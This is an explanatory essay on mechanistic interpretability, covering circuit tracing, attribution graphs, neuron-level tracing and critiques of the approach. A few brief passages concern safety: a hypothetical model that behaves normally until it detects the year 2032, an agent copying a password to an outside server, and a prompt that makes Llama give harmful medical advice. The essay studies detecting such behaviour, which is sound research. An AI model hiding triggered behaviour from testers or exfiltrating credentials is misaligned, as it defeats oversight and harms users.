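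Méloux and colleagues make a similar comparison with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and predict the same motions. On a practical view, it doesn't matter that an explanation has rivals, provided it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This view is reasonable when the rivals predict the same result for every intervention anyone might make. It doesn't apply to the explanation "only A matters" in the network with two copies of its input. If the signal carried a dangerous ability, an engineer who believed this explanation might remove only A, and the ability would remain because B is enough to produce it.

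## Tracing how parts combine to produce an answer

Accurate labels for all of a model's units would not show which units produced a particular answer or how each one affected the next. Circuit tracing tries to work this out one prompt at a time. Anthropic published two companion papers on it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

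### Building a replacement model

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the formulas are:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

y′₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E₃ holds the encoder weights, and a₃ lists the activations of the units that read from that layer. D₁₃ holds the decoder weights from layer 1's units to the output of layer 3. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

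Letting units write to several layers shortens the chains a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen units, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed these into units in the first layer. The shorter path may misrepresent the model, though, because it does not show that Copenhagen and Denmark units reinforced each other over several layers, as they did with ordinary transcoders.

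The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units, with about 88 active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with these units and tested it on text where the original had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's half the time. Its reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million units.

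A substitute that often chooses a different word is a poor guide to the original. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which restore whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and its rescaling factors. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and gets worse further away.

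### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of what the corrected model computes on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Each edge's value is the source node's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target, and the values of the edges into a unit add up to that unit's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Suppose the score for "Austin" gets 50% of its input from "say Austin" units, 20% directly from "Texas" units and 30% from an error node, and the "say Austin" units get 60% of their input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. For all paths in a graph at once, the calculation is

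B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A holds each node's inputs as shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group units with similar roles by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The main path in their graph had four steps:

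1. The token "Dallas" activates units for Dallas, which activate units for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates units for capitals, which activate units that promote naming a capital.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" units together activate "say Austin" units.
4. The "say Austin" units raise the score of "Austin".

The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", as one would expect if the model had partly memorised the answer. Both this shortcut and the two-step reasoning contributed to the model's output.

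To test the path, the researchers inhibited each group of units in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the units for Texas and activated those for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

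The Sacramento result is the most convincing of these, because the proposed mechanism predicts a specific answer that isn't in the prompt. The effects on other units are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers also usually set units to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than switching them off, and generally reported results for the layer where the effect was largest.

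Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on the research model. They ablated units and measured the effects on other units, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs estimated. When they made the same change in the original and the corrected model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less reliable than a short one.

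### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Tracing stops at an error node because nothing in the graph explains the error. In one representative graph from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% came from the tokens. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. Safety researchers particularly want to explain how models respond to odd inputs like this.

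The graphs also show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention went there, which is likely because "Aunt" came just before it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made a graph "essentially useless".

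Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added attention to the graphs. An attention head scores how well one token, the query, matches an earlier one, the key. Researchers can break this score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a head at the word "gleam" attends to the end of the line that finished with "dream". This head matches the "ea" sound, whereas a head that copies words would match identical tokens. The method is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 for every head and every two tokens. A team at Fudan University has instead trained substitute units for attention as well as for MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the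 resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

The graphs also omit inactive units, even though these units can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" units that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer, part of the reason may be that these units were off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". With only a single graph, they would have had to guess which of the millions of inactive units to add.

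Some labels in the graphs were also wrong. Addition is a good way to check labels, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and record when a unit fires. Based on examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one unit as detecting sums that end in 5. It detected only a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9, so it would not respond to 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for units for less well-defined subjects, such as refusals.

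### Tracing neurons instead

Many of these problems come from the replacement model, so researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, and Stanford University have tried to trace circuits without training one. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the hidden neurons of the MLP layers instead of the entries of the layers' output vectors. Earlier comparisons had used the output entries, which made neurons look like a poor choice. As with the residual stream, there is no particular reason to expect those entries to be meaningful.

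The rest of the improvement came from a better way of assigning credit, called RelP. To find how much a neuron contributed to the choice of "are" over "is", the researchers compare a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject:

credit = (activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for "are" would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. In a real network, this depends on the neuron's current activation and on everything after it, so the estimate can be misleading. RelP fixes attention patterns, rescaling factors and part of each activation function at their values on this input, which makes most of the network linear.

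Suppose a gated neuron has a gate sum of 2 and an up sum of −1.5. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × −1.5 = −2.64. If RelP treated 0.88 as a constant and multiplied each sum by its gradient, the two sums would each get a credit of −2.64, which together is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both credits to −1.32, so that they add up to the activation. This lets the researchers pass credit back through the layers without creating or losing any. It also takes one backward pass, while the older method, integrated gradients, took ten.

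They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences of each of four types, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. The test kept the chosen neurons as they were and set all others to their average activation:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score for the correct verb minus the score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means every neuron is at its average. For example, if m is 6 for the model, 0 for nothing and 5.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those 200 removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) units were no smaller for the same faithfulness, and they needed error terms.

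Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 needs on an average token, but the tests differ. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons explain only the choice between singular and plural. The connections between neurons were also much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

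They then asked the chat version of the model 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a transcoder: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The agreement is striking, but the researchers knew the groups in advance and left out 91% of the neurons they had traced. Some labels were also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

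The interventions are better evidence. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's first choice in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made it name the capital of another state, as it should if the model first works out which state contains the city. For most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital, so it would answer "Texas" to the question about Dallas.

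Neuron graphs and transcoder graphs may be more alike than their makers expected. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder units are single neurons "in disguise". Others seem to do more than copy one neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, two transcoder units involved in translating the Russian word for "red" each combined a few neurons, and sorted one neuron's mixed activations into cleaner groups.

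### Letting a program read the graph

Arora and colleagues conceded that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automated the grouping and labelling of neurons. The system records which tokens activated each neuron and which possible answers the neuron promoted across many related prompts. It then groups neurons with similar records, and language models describe each group.

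The system recovered the capitals circuit without human help. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group related to capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

The same work found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron fires are not enough to explain why it fired. Ordinary neuron labels, which are based on short snippets of text, can therefore miss the cause.

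The researchers also traced a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. When the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills", this rose to 88%, though 21% of the replies were now incoherent. Doubling the activity of a group triggered by "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Other researchers at Transluce had already found this prompt and measured how often 150 variants of it worked. But nobody had traced its circuit by hand, as they had for the capitals, so this is a fairer test. The analysis identifies which words mattered and some of the neurons that carried their effect, but reveals less about how the model decides whether advice is safe.

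### When the wording changes

A circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another set, even if people would regard both as the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on three models. They wrote variants of four simple tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tried it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

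In one task, the model had to read which object was in which box, such as a key in one and a rose in another, and then name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Results were more uniform for continuing a repeated sequence, where the circuits worked in both directions in all nine pairs. A circuit that works in only one direction may belong to a general mechanism that includes a simpler one, so not all of the 86 cases are evidence of separate mechanisms.

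A circuit can have high faithfulness whether it is one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than that of the separate circuits, although the addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Someone who thought the mixture was one task could not have told from the combined circuit's scores that it was two. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits.

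*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic. It found that models used different circuits for different sentence templates, and since the number of possible templates is practically unlimited, it concluded that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". That doesn't quite follow, because different circuits can share the steps that matter. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for 100 prompts per concept and found such a shared core. The graphs differed at the edges, but a small set of features recurred, most reliably for toxicity and sentiment.

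How consistent and task-specific a circuit appears depends on the size of its components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, recur across the prompts of a task, but removing them damages performance on other tasks just as much. Removing circuits made of neurons mostly damages performance on their own task, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt, so neither kind is the stable, task-specific mechanism that the word "circuit" suggests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Sun, who found that models with more consistent circuits across variants of an input generalise better to new inputs.

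### From many graphs to general rules

A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they describe the whole replacement model at once. Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to read, because interference gives many pairs of units strong connections that never matter, since the two are never active together. The researchers filtered these out by adjusting the weight V between a source unit s and a target unit t:

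adjusted weight = V × average(s × t) / average(t)

If both units fire with strength 1 and the source is active on half the tokens where the target is, the connection keeps half its weight. If they are never active together, its weight becomes zero. The filter made many more connections interpretable, but it can remove real ones. A unit that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time as that unit, so the filter may erase the connections that explain why "can't answer" units are off.

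The best results came from restricting the analysis to addition, where units that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from units for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This rule holds across many sums. Outside arithmetic, splitting often made transcoder units too specific for such rules. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all twelve.

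Another approach is to combine the graphs after making them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) asks for the same fact in several wordings, scores each feature on each wording, and discards features whose effect changes direction. It then averages the scores in two ways:

combined score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = ½, the result favours features that recur, and with p = 2 it favours those with a large effect on any one wording. The two can rank the same features in opposite orders:

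| Feature | Scores on four wordings | Combined score, p = ½ | Combined score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Feature A is the better candidate for a general rule about the fact, but feature B may matter more for explaining one odd answer.

Grouping the features in one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so combining thousands of graphs requires automation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to extra test prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features from their descriptions, at a cost of 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, this method found the intermediate state or country in 97. Strengthening the features for that state or country made the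 correct capital more likely, even on questions the studied model had got wrong.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A language model picked the ten most promising, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, the sentence was about a highway and had not mentioned water, but features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork". It continued with "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

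Each of these graphs explains one token. A model that reasons in writing may produce 10,000 tokens before it answers. Annotating a graph for every token, at 60 cents per graph, would cost $6,000, which a laboratory could afford for an important case. But each graph takes the preceding text as given, including text the model wrote, so someone would still have to connect the graphs and decide which of the 10,000 steps determined the answer. Errors in the labels would carry over from one step to the next. On arithmetic, where researchers already know much of the structure, Patel and colleagues found that their automatic labels were too coarse to capture it.

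## The argument that knowing the parts is not knowing the whole

These difficulties may only mean that the tools are new, but critics of mechanistic interpretability think that even a complete and accurate list of a network's parts would not explain how the network works. The best experiment on this question used a microprocessor instead of a neural network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, to see how much of that understanding the methods would recover.

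### A chip with every transistor on record

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered early home computers such as the Apple I. The Visual6502 team had already removed its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches. A simulator built from this wiring diagram could start up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator recorded the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

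Engineers explain the chip in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. An instruction to add two numbers, for example, connects two small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so Jonas and Kording call a finding such as a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading".

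Arithmetic shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose that removing a transistor stops an adder from carrying. The damaged adder still gets 4 + 3 right, because in binary 0100 + 0011 needs no carrying and gives 0111, or 7. But for 6 + 3, which is 0110 + 0011, it gives 0101, or 5, instead of 9. If Donkey Kong is the only game that has to carry while starting up, it will be the only game that fails.

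The other methods also found patterns that were partly real but not very informative:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly favour certain brightness levels | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
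| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Summarise all the activity as six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

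Jonas and Kording knew the exact behaviour of every transistor and every connection, and they could intervene wherever they liked, but they still could not explain the machine as a whole.

The experiment is weaker evidence against current interpretability research than against the neuroscience of 2017. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers usually choose narrow tasks, such as naming a state capital. They also swap values between runs, which is a more specific test than removal. The equivalent on the chip would be to copy a register's contents from one run into another and check whether the next sum changed to match.

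The chip also had designers, so a good high-level description of it existed before anyone ran the experiment. The failure shows that reasonable methods can miss such a description, but not whether a trained network has one.

People who make this kind of argument about AI often combine three claims, though someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that a large network has too many parts for anyone to hold in mind. The second is that its behaviour comes from how the parts are organised, which has to be described separately. The third is that its behaviour also depends on things outside the network, such as the training data and the situation in which people use it.

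### Too many parts

The chip is poor evidence that the difficulty comes from the number of parts. A list of its 3,510 transistors fits in a spreadsheet, and students learn how a processor works without memorising one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott rely much more on size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an explanation a person could hold in mind might have to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

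Proponents of this argument are surely right that no paragraph can replace a large model, but few researchers are looking for one. Engineers have no such paragraph for the 6502 microprocessor either. They have separate explanations of how it fetches an instruction and how it adds, and a way to find the explanation they need. Similarly, a short explanation of why a model answered "Austin" can be correct and useful even if it isn't enough to rebuild the model.

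Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is stronger. A short description keeps the general pattern but drops the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They describe a 2021 study of BERT in which the sentences that most activated a neuron had a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

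Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that people should plan as if the mechanistic approach will fail. Their examples are good reason to distrust labels and circuits that researchers have tested on only one kind of text. They are weaker grounds for predicting that the whole approach will fail, especially since the essay appeared in May 2025, before most of the recent work on neurons and automated tracing.

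The best reply to the claim about the number of parts is that no person has to hold them all in mind. AI agents wrote and tested the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to select neurons. Cammarata also wants agents to run experiments on networks, at a scale no human team could manage.

Automation helps much more with parts than with combinations of parts. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons. If an agent could describe one neuron for 10 cents, describing them all would cost about $44,000, which a university department could afford. But the model has about 95 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and at 10 cents a pair, testing them all would cost $9.5 billion. Testing every group of three would cost far more. An automated researcher therefore also needs some idea of which combinations are worth testing.

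Relying on such agents may produce an explanation that no human can follow. It could still be useful, because people can use it to make predictions and check them, or to change the network in ways predicted to have a particular result. ARC would accept such an explanation, but people who want to understand the model themselves would not. They would also need a reason to trust the agents on cases that nobody had checked.

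### The organisation of the parts

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet its temperature, pressure and composition are enough for most predictions about it. A large number of parts is manageable if a simple description captures their collective behaviour, but finding that description is harder.

The physicist Philip Anderson made the classic case for separate levels of description in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the rest of science from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that need their own concepts.

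In neuroscience, the usual reference is David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's three levels of analysis. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that we already know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of the weights and multiplications, but often know little about the algorithm.

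The network that adds numbers modulo 113 is an exception:

| Level | The network that adds modulo 113 | The adder in a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find the remainder of a + b | Add two binary numbers |
| Algorithmic | Turn the numbers into angles and combine them | Add each column and carry |
| Implementation | About 227,000 weights | Transistors and wires |

A neuron label is more informative than a list of weights, but it does not describe an algorithm. Someone could correctly label most of this network's neurons "responds to one frequency" without discovering that the network adds angles.

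The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires knowledge of a system's functional organisation, which is how its relevant components work together. Those components can be neurons, circuits or patterns spread over many units. Kästner and Crook object to the common approach of explaining one decision at a time with whichever tool suits it, because a collection of such explanations does not show how the system will respond to something new.

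One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the important part of the image would point to the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the error easy to explain and suggested that other labels would cause similar errors.

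The example supports looking inside a model, but it also suggests that Kästner and Crook ask for more than safety always requires. They want explanations that capture a trained model's entire functional structure, yet knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to anticipate a class of errors in CLIP. How much of a model's organisation someone needs to know depends on the question they want to answer.

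Kästner and Crook think that explaining a whole system is compatible with studying its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more inclined to treat the two as competing strategies. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They observe that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and infer that the organisation of components matters more than any single component.

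A high-level description also needs checking against the parts. In the *Parasite Features* experiment on two-digit addition, changing two dimensions altered the model's answer, although deleting them hardly affected its accuracy. A researcher who works only from the top down could therefore steer a model and still be wrong about how it works.

A high-level description can sometimes be derived directly from a low-level one. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions. The full table of connections has 25 million entries, but six numbers describe the network's state, and because the network is linear, 36 more describe how those six influence one another over time. Another 30,000 numbers, six for each unit, convert this short description back into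 the activity of individual units, so a researcher can compare the short description's predictions with what the units do.

In less convenient cases, someone has to guess the structure first. Jonas and Kording thought that the right hypothesis about their chip would be "reasonably easy to test" but hard to find. The same is true of the network that multiplies modulo 113. Its structure appeared only after Nguyen used number theory to relabel the inputs, an idea that better tests would not have supplied.

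High-level descriptions are also more reliable for chips than for networks. A logic gate that receives a slightly weak signal still outputs a clean 0 or 1, so small errors disappear at each step, and an engineer can safely ignore exact voltages. Neural networks generally don't correct errors this way. If a description preserved 95% of the relevant information at each of ten layers, and the losses accumulated independently, only about 60% would remain at the end. This may partly explain why attribution graphs become less reliable over long chains of steps.

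Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a low-level explanation may be difficult or impossible to turn into a higher-level one, though they call this limit surmountable. The reply to the claim about organisation is therefore only partly reassuring, because researchers can build and test higher-level descriptions from lower ones but cannot assume that a good one exists for every behaviour.

### What comes from outside the network

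Kording also worked on a different argument, about how much a network has to learn from the world. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by contrasting a network's training code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand all of them. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say in comparably simple terms how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

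Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without losing. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. They suggest that the useful rules for Go have a heavy tail, so after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

Suppose there are a million rules, each with a value inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth is worth a tenth as much as the first. The top 1,000 rules would provide only 52% of the total value, and the top 100,000 would provide 84%. If each rule were instead worth half as much as the one before it, the top three would provide 87.5%. A list of a model's most important mechanisms could therefore be a nearly complete explanation or a poor one, depending on how quickly the mechanisms' value falls with rank.

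Much of what people know about ordinary objects is also hard to compress. Balloons may be rubber or foil, clowns carry them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them must have learned them from the world and stored them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore reject comparing the brain to a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They argue that no compact description could do what the brain does in areas where the world itself has no compact description. They recommend studying how a system learns, including its architecture, learning rule and the objective it optimises.

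This is a good argument that a full explanation of a language model must be long, but a long explanation can still be orderly. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but anyone can use it because the rule for finding a number is simple. If a model stores facts about balloons in a regular way, researchers could describe the storage method briefly and keep the facts in a searchable list. Go is a harder case because judging a position may depend on thousands of considerations that affect one another, and there may be no simple rule for finding the relevant ones.

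CLIP shows that knowing how a system learns is not enough either. Its designers knew how they had trained it, but according to Kästner and Crook, no one would have foreseen its errors with paper labels from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers explained the errors by examining the structure that CLIP had learned.

Training affects a finished network only through its weights, so two networks with identical weights would respond identically to the same input, even if they had been trained differently. Training history can explain why a network came to have a mechanism and suggest where to look for one, but a complete account of how the network works now does not have to include that history.

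*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate a model's training history in ways that are impossible with a brain. It also cites evidence that networks usually become simpler inside when they stop memorising examples and begin to generalise. So training can replace a mass of detail with something more compact, at least where the data follow a general rule.

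A more serious limit is that people generally use a model as part of a larger system, which can include search tools, a method for choosing among possible next words, and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of one model may not explain how such a system behaves, just as a study of individual birds may not explain how a flock moves.

*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further, arguing that an advanced AI system and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to find out what they will do together is to run the system in that exact environment. Small prediction errors do accumulate when an AI agent's actions change what it sees next. If someone could predict each step with 99% accuracy, and a single mistake ruined the rest, they would predict a sequence of 50 steps correctly only 61% of the time.

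But people concerned with safety seldom need to know every step. They may only want to know whether an agent will ever copy a password to an outside server. A system can be unpredictable in detail and still have reliable general properties. For example, we can predict that July will be warmer than January without predicting each day's weather. According to the essay itself, coarse models of the system could make reliable predictions, though only about a limited range of things.

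Tests that run the system may miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10 million uses, a million tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, although a billion uses would produce about 100 failures. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of testing in ordinary conditions would reveal this. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such problems, and he and his colleagues have tested several on transformers with one to four layers. Because testers cannot reproduce every context in advance, the argument that behaviour depends on context is also a reason to examine the model's internals.

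### How much would count as understanding?

In October 2026, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton works on the problem himself, as vice president of research at ARC. *returning to arc* describes ARC's agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

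Hilton's estimate seems to contradict Cammarata's figure of about 90% for neuron poles with a single main job, but both could be right, because the percentage of a model's "inner workings" that is understood depends on what one counts. Someone who had correctly labelled every neuron in Qwen3-8B, and understood how 9.5 million pairs of them interact, would understand 100% of the neurons and 0.01% of the pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Dmitry Vaintrob, make the related point that one can only interpret a network at a given level of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Hilton's figure is best treated as an informed judgement that very little of the work is done, rather than a measurement.

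Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, proposes a standard that would be easier to check. He expects people who understand a model to be able to predict its thoughts in advance. This is a good test in one respect, because it is much easier to invent a convincing explanation after seeing what a model did.

Taken literally, the standard is too strict or too lenient, depending on whether computers may help. No human could meet it unaided, because anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman Go program would play as well as the program. But if computers are allowed, a second copy of the same network predicts the first perfectly and explains nothing. A more useful standard would require people to use the explanation, without running the model, to predict how it will handle a kind of input that nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues met this standard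 on a small scale when they used a circuit that averages brackets to predict that their model would misread long nested lists. Nobody has done the same for most of what a leading model does.

### Explanatory optimism

Attempts to extend such small successes to whole models assume what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of these systems' important behaviour. The class is meant to consist of systems whose explanations are about as complex as those people can grasp, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work.

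The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, meaning concepts that no translation into human terms could capture. A concept that people do not have yet is not necessarily alien, since they might learn it with effort or a good explanation. Researchers could locate alien concepts in a model and measure their effects, but could never understand what the concepts meant.

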